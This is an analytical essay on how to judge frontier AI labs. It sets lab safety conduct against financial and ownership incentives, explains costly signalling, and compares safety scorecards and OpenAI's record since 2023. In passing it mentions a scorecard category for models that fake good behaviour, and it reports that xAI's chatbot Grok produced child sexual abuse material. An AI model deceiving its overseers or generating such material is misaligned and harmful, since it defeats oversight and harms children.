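# Judging AI labs by their safety conduct and by their incentives

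## The two kinds of evidence about an AI lab

A frontier lab is a company or division that trains AI models that are among the most capable. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta's AI division; xAI, which belongs to SpaceX; and DeepSeek in China. Some of these companies say their products could do enormous harm. When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. So governments, investors and prospective employees want to know which labs handle the danger well, and they mostly have to judge from outside.

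People judging an AI lab have two kinds of evidence. One is safety conduct, what the lab observably does about safety, such as testing its models, disclosing the results, guarding against theft, delaying or refusing things, and keeping or dropping its commitments. The other is structural incentives, the pressures that its revenue, funding, ownership, staff pay and competitive position create, whoever runs it.

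An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how the two kinds of evidence can conflict. On 30 April 2024, *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) announced an unfunded one-person website that scored frontier labs on their safety practices. Two days later, a commenter who writes as Linch asked how much people should change their minds when labs do "kind of reasonable" things but their incentives and place in the industry point the other way. The site rated OpenAI and Anthropic as the least bad labs. Linch thought their position was really bad for safety, and contrasted it with that of a lab inside a large technology company, where AI is one of many sources of revenue.

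Linch compared standalone labs, whose survival depends on their own AI revenue and on outside investors, with parent-owned labs, which belong to a company with other income. The scorecard and the ownership argument led to opposite rankings.

### Where the pressure comes from

"Incentives" is a loose word, and it covers at least four different things.

The most obvious incentive is dependence on revenue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic's customers mostly pay by use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth than planned could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts the company's computing agreements at $475 billion over the next decade, most of them noncancelable, and notes that two customers supply about a fifth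 of its revenue. These commitments give Anthropic a strong reason not to delay releasing a finished model. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, pointed out that the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026. It could survive a delay of some months, though the delay would threaten its growth.

When a lab has a parent company, the parent's finances matter more than the lab's own sales. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google announced plans in June 2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. Few standalone companies could raise that much whenever they needed it. But a parent that raises that much for AI will want a return, so its wealth changes the financial pressure on the lab without necessarily removing it.

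Staff pay can affect whether employees will object when a lab cuts corners. Linch noted that Google DeepMind's employees hold stock in Google's parent, Alphabet, so most of the variation in their earnings would not come from AI, at least in the short term. The value of a standalone lab's stock depends almost entirely on AI, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* observed that share listings by Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could make many of their employees very wealthy. Anthropic is unusual in that, by thezvi's account, its employees get a special class of voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they pledge to charity. Employees can't spend pledged stock on themselves, but they may still want its value to rise.

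The last is competitive strategy. Linch's example was Meta's alleged "scorched Earth" approach of making language models so cheap and widely available that rivals cannot earn much by selling them. A company with that plan has a reason to give its models away even at a loss, and nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded it.

### Behaviour under pressure and total risk

People who argue about whether a lab is "good" are often answering different questions. Some want to know how the lab will behave when safety requires it to give something up, and others whether its existence makes the world safer or more dangerous.

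In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing out models of their own, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, says that the tests took almost a week, that the team found the model less capable than it had feared, and that Anthropic released it slightly late. This is real but limited evidence of how the lab behaves. Amodei accepted a short delay at an awkward moment, but because the tests came out well, nobody learned what he would have done if the results had required a six-month delay.

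Even complete sincerity about safety doesn't settle how a lab affects total risk. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their worries. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, agreed that Anthropic's employees were concerned but still objected to the company, because if even worried people are building AI, it seems acceptable for anybody to build it.

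In July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Anthropic's belief that nobody can lead on safety through theory and white papers alone, and that the work requires building advanced models. Amodei also argues for a "race to the top", in which one lab shows that a responsible practice is workable and others copy it because they compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes that mechanism but replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to race too, and that a lab could set an example from second place.

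The main question is how rivals respond, and inspecting Anthropic's own conduct can't answer it. A lab can therefore earn the best safety grade in the industry and a reasonable critic can still think it should never have opened.

### Costly signals

Anyone can claim to care about safety. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Sarita Rosenstock (2023) argues that statements of ethical commitment cannot on their own signal ethical intent, because they would first have to correlate reliably with ethical behaviour. Among other things, she asks how hard a signal is to fake.

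The usual remedy is to look for costly signals. A costly signal is an act that is informative because an actor without the claimed intention would find it too costly. The theory comes from economics and the study of international crises, where governments have strong reasons to bluff. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied it to AI using four mechanisms from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Quek derived them from two yes-or-no properties: whether the sender bears the cost at the time or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards.

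| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | CSET's example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the time | No | Investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the time | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost by following through | Investment in more interpretable models |

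Labs have done something close to each of these.

*Tying hands.* Anthropic made a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. A promise like this does a company no harm until the company breaks it, and then the harm depends on what an angry public can do. Anthropic dropped the commitment in early 2026. The Next Web reports that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Whatever that did to the company's reputation, investors still bought $81 billion of its shares in November, so the promise had bound Anthropic less tightly than it seemed to.

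In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* calls this step unusual. The hours spent on the card are a sunk cost, because the company can't get them back whatever it does next. But a long document takes few resources for a firm of its size, and publishing this one also showed the world how capable the model was.

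CSET's report classed Anthropic's delay in releasing its first Claude chatbot as an installment cost. The company held Claude back until another firm had released a similar product, and gave up the revenue it might have earned in the meantime. The report compared this favourably with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time. By her account, as reported by Fortune (2024), tensions with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came to a head after the report was published. She and three other directors then fired him.

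A sender incurs *reducible costs* when it pays part of the cost of keeping a promise in advance. By mid-2025, Anthropic expected to have a model soon that could give people with basic technical knowledge significant help with weapons of mass destruction. Its own policy required stronger safeguards for such a model, and Infobae reports that the company had already started to build them. Anthropic would have needed that work anyway if it kept to the policy, but much of the money was wasted if it meant to abandon the policy.

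Quek also tested how people react to the four mechanisms. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a story in which one country threatens another with war over a piece of territory, and set the cost of sending the threat at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry it out. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a low cost made the threat no more believable than no cost, while a high cost made it clearly more believable. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable even when they were low. These results suggest that audiences give little weight to small sacrifices. But the experiments measured what people believe about threats between invented countries, so they can't show which signals from a company are reliable.

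A signal is informative when it is harder for some senders to send than for others. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Andrew Little writes that some messages are easier to send for those with favourable information. An expensive act is not evidence of a lab's care if a careless lab would find it equally attractive.

Anthropic's most recent delay shows how hard this is to judge. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% the same day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* concludes that investors did not see the delay as a cost, and adds that no outsider saw the original start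 date or will see the new one.

That goes a little too far. Tech Trenches itself says that an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy. A lab can also lose part of its lead over rivals while its share price goes up. The complaint about checking is stronger. Tech Trenches accepts that something was moved, because the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there carries legal risk, but only Anthropic knows how much it gave up.

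The absence of a costly signal can also mislead, because a lab that sends none may be careless or may be unable to afford one. Rosenstock warns that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success, and that even well-intentioned companies may be unable to afford better practices. Structural incentives therefore affect how conduct should be interpreted, since they determine how much good conduct costs a lab. The same three-month delay could lose a standalone lab its next funding round but give a parent-owned lab only a bad quarter. An observer who knows the finances will treat the standalone lab's delay as stronger evidence of commitment to safety.

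A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a careful lab would delay a worrying model six times in ten and a careless lab would do so twice in ten. The ratio is 3, so an observer who sees a delay should triple the odds that the lab is careful. If nearly every lab, careful or not, publishes a safety framework (a policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what the lab will do when a model reaches them), the ratio for having one is close to 1, and an observer who sees one should barely change the odds.

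### Testing the evidence against the record

To find out which kind of evidence deserves more weight, one can compare what happened in a lab's history with what its conduct and its incentives each led observers to expect. If incentives keep predicting the outcome when conduct suggested a different one, Linch's worry was right.

Expectations formed after the fact about what a lab's incentives would lead it to do tend to match what it did. Someone who already knows that a lab broke a promise will find the incentives behind it obvious and overlook equally strong incentives that led to nothing. The best protection is to use dated predictions that people wrote before the outcome was known.

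One such record is a May 2024 exchange under the same announcement of AI Lab Watch. A commenter named Dan H called OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to a safety team a hard and huge commitment. Stein-Perlman answered that the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and might amount to quite little by 2027. Dan H replied that OpenAI employees outside the team were complaining that the team had too much. Both gave their views and reasons in public, so later readers can check them against events without guessing what people thought at the time.

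Dated predictions can still be hard to judge. After reading Anthropic's prospectus in the autumn of 2026, thezvi wrote that the company would not slow the frontier on its own. About a month later, Amodei announced the six-week delay, with no matching promise from any rival. Read literally, the prediction failed. But a defender could say that delaying a private schedule by six weeks does not meaningfully slow the frontier, and thezvi had not specified how long a delay would have to be to count.

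## What safety scorecards measure

A scorecard gives each lab a dated score for its safety conduct, so readers can later check whether the labs that scored well went on to behave well. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its *AI Safety Index* about twice a year. The latest edition, the fourth (2026), grades nine companies.

### How the Index works

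Staff at the institute gather facts on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. The indicators fall into six domains: Information Sharing (ten indicators), Current Harms (nine), Risk Assessment (six), Safety Frameworks (four), Existential Safety (four), and Governance and Accountability (four). The latest edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from the companies' own documents, and the rest from benchmarks, press reports and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered.

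Seven reviewers, most of them professors who study machine learning or AI governance, then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew about. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score, using the American scale where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

Each domain makes up a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means the reviewers all gave a C or half gave an A and half an F.

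| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current Harms | Existential Safety | Information Sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | 0.88 | C- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | 0.87 | C- | F | D | No |
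| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | D- | No |
| Mistral (France) | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

Existential Safety covers a lab's plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute's summary gives C- as the highest grade in this domain, but its grade table shows nothing above a D+. On the reviewers' scale, a D means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans. The three leaders avoided an F mainly because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers. The institute lists 46 such publications since 2023 from Anthropic, which ranked first, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta and none from xAI.

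### What the Index records about ownership

Only one of the 37 indicators, Company Structure and Mandate, deals with who owns a lab. If a reviewer weighted the four indicators in its domain equally, this one would make up about 4% of the overall score.

The institute defines the indicator as whether a company's legal structure, ownership and duties to shareholders let it put safety ahead of short-term financial pressure. The grading sheet, which holds the facts the reviewers saw, is almost entirely about legal form, even though the definition sounds like Linch's question.

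Anthropic's entry describes a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholder returns with a stated public purpose. It also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose a growing share of its board. OpenAI's entry describes a nonprofit foundation that controls a public benefit corporation. xAI's entry covers the company's sale to SpaceX in February 2026 and how it gave up its public benefit status in May 2024 while still claiming it in court. Google DeepMind's entry reads only "For-profit company (part of Google)", and the entries for Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read only "For-profit company".

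No entry gives a company's revenue, cash, debts or the share of its income that comes from AI. The few dollar figures are the value of the OpenAI foundation's stake, the foundation's planned spending and the price of xAI. The entries also omit Google's other income, the main reason to think DeepMind faces less pressure. In its survey, the institute does ask about one kind of financial dependence, whether the outside evaluators who test a company's models depend on that company for business.

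Where ownership does affect the grades, it probably helps the standalone labs, because Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted unusual legal forms and DeepMind has not. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers considered OpenAI's new public benefit corporation better than a purely for-profit one. Linch's argument points in the opposite direction, but the grades are not evidence against it. This has the small advantage that an observer who combines the grades with a separate judgement of incentives will count almost nothing twice.

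In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), reviewers repeatedly remarked that without independent oversight, companies could not resist profit-driven incentives to cut corners. But they were describing companies in general, and the scores don't show which labs those incentives affect most.

### AI Lab Watch and the security gap

AI Lab Watch (2025), Stein-Perlman's scorecard, had a narrower aim. Stein-Perlman listed actions that would lower the risk of a catastrophe from future AI, looked for public evidence that labs were taking them, and weighted the results by judgement. Stein-Perlman redid the content from scratch in May 2025, and the last update that the Future of Life Institute knew of in mid-2026 dated from September 2025, so the scores are now history. These were the top three labs in July 2025:

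| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preparing for models that fake good behaviour | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Doing and supporting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing catastrophic misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
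| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |

Meta scored 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3%, and DeepSeek 1%. No category covers ownership or finances. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman admitted not feeling great about the numbers and called the site mostly a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 100% or 37% meant. The scores mean little as absolute measures, but they show where two labs differ.

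The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) scored OpenAI above Google DeepMind, 2.10 to 1.76. AI Lab Watch ranked them the other way round that month. Stein-Perlman gave DeepMind more credit for safety research and planning, while the institute praised OpenAI for publishing its whistleblowing policy, describing in detail how its models should behave and answering the survey thoroughly. So whether OpenAI, the standalone lab, or DeepMind, the parent-owned one, comes second depends partly on how much a rater values such disclosure. Both scorecards put Anthropic first, but they are not fully independent, since the institute now builds its list of safety research on AI Lab Watch's.

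Public evidence is least useful for judging security. A lab has to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. When AI Lab Watch launched in 2024, a commenter wrote that Google had better information security than OpenAI and Anthropic because it had much more experience protecting assets. Stein-Perlman agreed, but replied that objective criteria and public information could hardly capture how good a lab's security is, and asked for suggestions. One commenter answered that Google uses physical login keys while other places don't reliably do even that, but wasn't sure what a good checklist would look like.

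A year later, DeepMind scored 5% for security and Anthropic 3%. After weighting, this two-point lead added about a quarter of a percentage point to DeepMind's total. If Google's long security experience makes DeepMind much harder to steal from, the scorecard did not capture one of the clearest safety benefits of having a large parent company.

The gap matters more as models improve. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI used to say their models had no dangerous capabilities. The companies then began to say that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, and that they prevent this with filters that block harmful answers and security that keeps extremists from stealing the weights. Outsiders can try to get past the filters, but they have no comparable way to test the security.

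### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the government's wording. A company got a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

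OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Meta had 66.7%, Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%. OpenAI and Google are only two indicators apart out of 30, a small gap given that the scorers initially disagreed about one pair in four.

OpenAI got 83% from Wang and colleagues and 17% from AI Lab Watch because the two scorecards use very different standards. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that contradicted them. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman looked for measures that would help against far more capable models, and found few.

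On weight security, the results are the reverse of what Stein-Perlman and the commenter believed about Google. Of the three points available, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two each, Google and Amazon got one each, and the other eleven companies got none. Google may be worse at protecting weights, or it may just publish less about how it does so. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that complete openness about such security could undermine it.

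Google did better on an indicator more closely related to whether a company can resist commercial pressure. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller company, could show that they empower their trust and safety teams, which both did by making those teams' assessments part of the process before a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic did not get a point for this.

### Whether the grades predicted anything

Anthropic has ranked first in all four editions of the AI Safety Index. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the next two places each time and have swapped places once.

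| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | not graded | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The grades were more stable than the conduct behind them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants on biological risk, and for not training its models on user data. In December the institute reported that Anthropic's latest risk assessment had no such trial and that the company had moved towards training on user interactions by default. Anthropic's score rose by 0.03 over those five months, even though two of the main reasons for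 its top grade no longer held.

The pause commitments are a harder test, because keeping one could set a lab back badly. The 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. These four had scored between 0.65 and 2.13 in the first edition. A good score didn't identify a lab that would keep its pledge, though it may have been related to how long the lab kept it. Stein-Perlman dates OpenAI's rewrite of its framework to April 2025, while Anthropic kept its pledge until early 2026.

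Ownership didn't identify one either, since two of the four are standalone labs and two have rich parent companies. All four face competition. According to one reviewer, the developers' frameworks all share a clause under which they no longer require strict application when competitors don't apply similar practices. So Linch was right to worry about incentives, but this episode doesn't support the idea that a parent company's money protects a lab from them. Four cases are not many, and labs such as DeepSeek and Mistral never published a framework, so they had nothing to go back on.

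The grades barely reflected the retreat. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- between December and July, even though one reviewer wrote that its change had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The reviewers also said Anthropic had the most detailed framework, with clear definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews. A lab can evidently raise this grade by writing a better document, even if it commits to less.

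The lower ranks are much less stable. In December 2025 xAI was fourth and Meta sixth, but only 0.07 points separated them. By July 2026 Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. Of the two, only xAI had answered the December survey, and only Meta answered the 2026 one. Meta improved in four domains, most of all in Information Sharing, but fell from D+ to D- in Current Harms, where the institute had just added indicators for major incidents and military use. xAI lost a full grade in both governance and Information Sharing.

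xAI already had an F for Current Harms in December. By the next edition the reviewers were citing reports that Grok, its chatbot, had produced child sexual abuse material on a large scale. Anyone deciding how far to trust xAI in December would have learned more from that one F than from its fourth place.

### Labs that publish more

All three scorecards favour labs that publish more. Answering the Future of Life Institute's survey is itself an indicator in its Index. The institute admits that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues observe that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

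This hurts Chinese labs most. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to both Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, but cautioned that self-governance and information sharing are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture and that China already regulates advanced AI. Later editions of the scorecard gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in December and then fell by more than half, though the company published no safety framework during that time. Swings this large suggest that when a company discloses little, its score depends heavily on how reviewers interpret the missing information.

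In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the Index penalises its approach of letting customers download its models and build in their own safety controls. Axios also pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A reader who rejects that goal has reason to discount the indicator, though it is only one of 37.

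The best reply to the charge of bias is that disclosure is part of safety conduct. When a lab publishes its test results, outsiders can find the mistakes and other labs can learn from them. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued that companies' test reports mostly failed to support their safety claims, an argument that was possible only because the companies had released the reports. Publishing is also some evidence that a lab's results are good, since a lab with bad results has more to lose from it.

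That reply is convincing for test results but much weaker for security, where a careful lab has good reasons to keep quiet. If a lab says nothing about dangerous capabilities, an observer should count that against it, but should infer very little if the lab doesn't disclose how it guards its weights.

A rough way to check how much the bias affects the ranking is to leave out Information Sharing and recalculate from the published letter grades. The top four and the bottom three stay in the same order. But most of the other domains also rely on company documents, so Current Harms, which draws on outside benchmarks and reported incidents, is a better check. Anthropic still leads there with a B-, but OpenAI loses its advantage over Google DeepMind, as both get a C, and Meta drops below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

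## OpenAI: safety pledges and commercial growth since 2023

OpenAI has come second in the last three editions of the AI Safety Index. Since 2023 it has also closed several safety teams, loosened its safety framework and begun preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about a trillion dollars. It made its best-known safety promises before most of its money came in, so its record shows what happened to those promises as it had more money at stake.

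### A nonprofit that needed a large investor

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI added a subsidiary that could take investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors could earn only a capped return. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as a person, benefits all of humanity. The board could legally withdraw a profitable product it thought was dangerous.

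In practice OpenAI depended on Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, but had no seat on the board. In 2023 an observer would have expected the directors to win a fight over safety based on OpenAI's legal form, but Microsoft to win based on OpenAI's funding.

### The 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It called the work superalignment, after alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their makers intend. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

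Many people took this to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the team had 20% of OpenAI's compute, and the South China Morning Post ran a headline to the same effect.

The wording promised much less. As Stein-Perlman pointed out in 2024, it excluded any computing power OpenAI bought later and spread the 20% over four years. Further down the page, OpenAI also dedicated the computing power to superintelligence alignment as a whole, which it expected many teams to work on, so the new team was not entitled to all of it.

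OpenAI's pledge can be read in two ways, and the amount of computing promised depends on which is meant. As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI could do 100 units of computing a year in July 2023, and its capacity then doubled every year. Over four years it would do 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. If the pledge meant a fifth of the original capacity in each of the four years, it came to 80 units, or about 5% of the total. If it meant a fifth of a single stock of 100 units, used up over four years, it came to 20 units, or about 1.3%.

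Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got the computing power. Stein-Perlman had low expectations, but even he had assumed that OpenAI would deliver the little it had promised. The complaint concerned only one team, however, and the pledge covered many teams until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say that it had not broken its word. Outsiders can't hold a company to such a promise when only the company knows how much computing power it has and what share goes to the promised work.

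### Who held power in November 2023

When Toner and three other directors fired Altman on 17 November 2023, they said he had not been consistently candid with them. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back in charge within the week, and only one of the four directors who had voted against him kept a seat on the board.

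The directors had used the power that the legal structure gave them, but that power was weak because OpenAI's value lay in its staff and in computers that belonged to Microsoft. Both could move to another company in days, so Microsoft could influence the outcome without a vote.

It did need the staff, though, and they had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the sale would have collapsed along with the company. It would be unfair to attribute the letter to greed alone, because the board had barely explained itself. It hadn't told employees that Altman was about to do something dangerous, so nobody had asked them to choose between safety and their shares. The episode is strong evidence about who could overrule the board, but weaker evidence about what would happen if directors stopped a launch and published a convincing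 safety reason.

### Closing teams and rewriting the rules

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the superalignment team less than a year after announcing it. Leike complained publicly that safety culture had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI later closed two more groups that worked on long-term safety, AGI Readiness and, in early 2026, Mission Alignment, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

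In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which judged whether models could cause a catastrophe, and had moved its senior people into other groups. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) gives the company's response that the team still existed and that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts the specialists still work at OpenAI under separate leaders, and the disagreement is mostly over whether they are still a team.

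A company can close a team and continue the team's work, so what rules the remaining staff apply and who can overrule them matter more than whether the team still exists. OpenAI's safety framework is the Preparedness Framework. The company described the first version as a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023) and replaced it in April 2025.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified the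 safeguards required, so the company itself decides how long the halt lasts.

The second version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

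A reasonable argument for this is that once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding it. But a standard that only has to be higher than the least careful rival's will fall whenever that rival lowers its own. The framework's internal safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, and the requirement to tell the public doesn't apply to that judgment.

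The safety group only advises. OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

OpenAI also removed persuasion, such as the use of AI to manipulate voters, from the list of tracked risks, because it didn't fit the new definition of severe harm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). But he was happy overall that it had updated the document, which nobody had forced it to do.

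### The restructuring and the money

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business. Investors had good reason to want this change. SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round the following March and reserved the right to halve the amount if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

OpenAI got only part of what it had proposed. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October the business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors and holds about a quarter of the shares. Microsoft holds a slightly larger stake. Public officials thus preserved the nonprofit's formal authority, but it is unclear whether that authority would survive another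 crisis like the one in November 2023.

OpenAI's revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13 billion in 2025, and by August 2026 it had reached an annual rate of about $40 billion. Spending also grew. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reports that the company spent nearly three dollars in 2025 for every dollar it took in.

OpenAI's headline loss for that year, $39 billion, makes its finances look worse than they were. About $30 billion of it was an accounting charge, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO*. Under the old structure, investors held convertible rights instead of ordinary shares, and accountants treated the rising value of those rights as a cost. Without the restructuring charges and other non-cash items, the loss was $8 billion.

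In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. That would cover many years of losses at the 2025 rate, but the company plans to spend far more. ITWeb's *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* cites reports of data centre commitments of $600 billion by 2030, about five times what OpenAI raised in March, and notes that Microsoft takes a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI has enough money to displease investors for a few months, but it needs their continued funding to build what it has planned.

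### A delay with two explanations

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026. In September, Altman told Fortune that the listing would not happen that year. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). A company that delays a huge share sale because of safety seems to be making a sacrifice.

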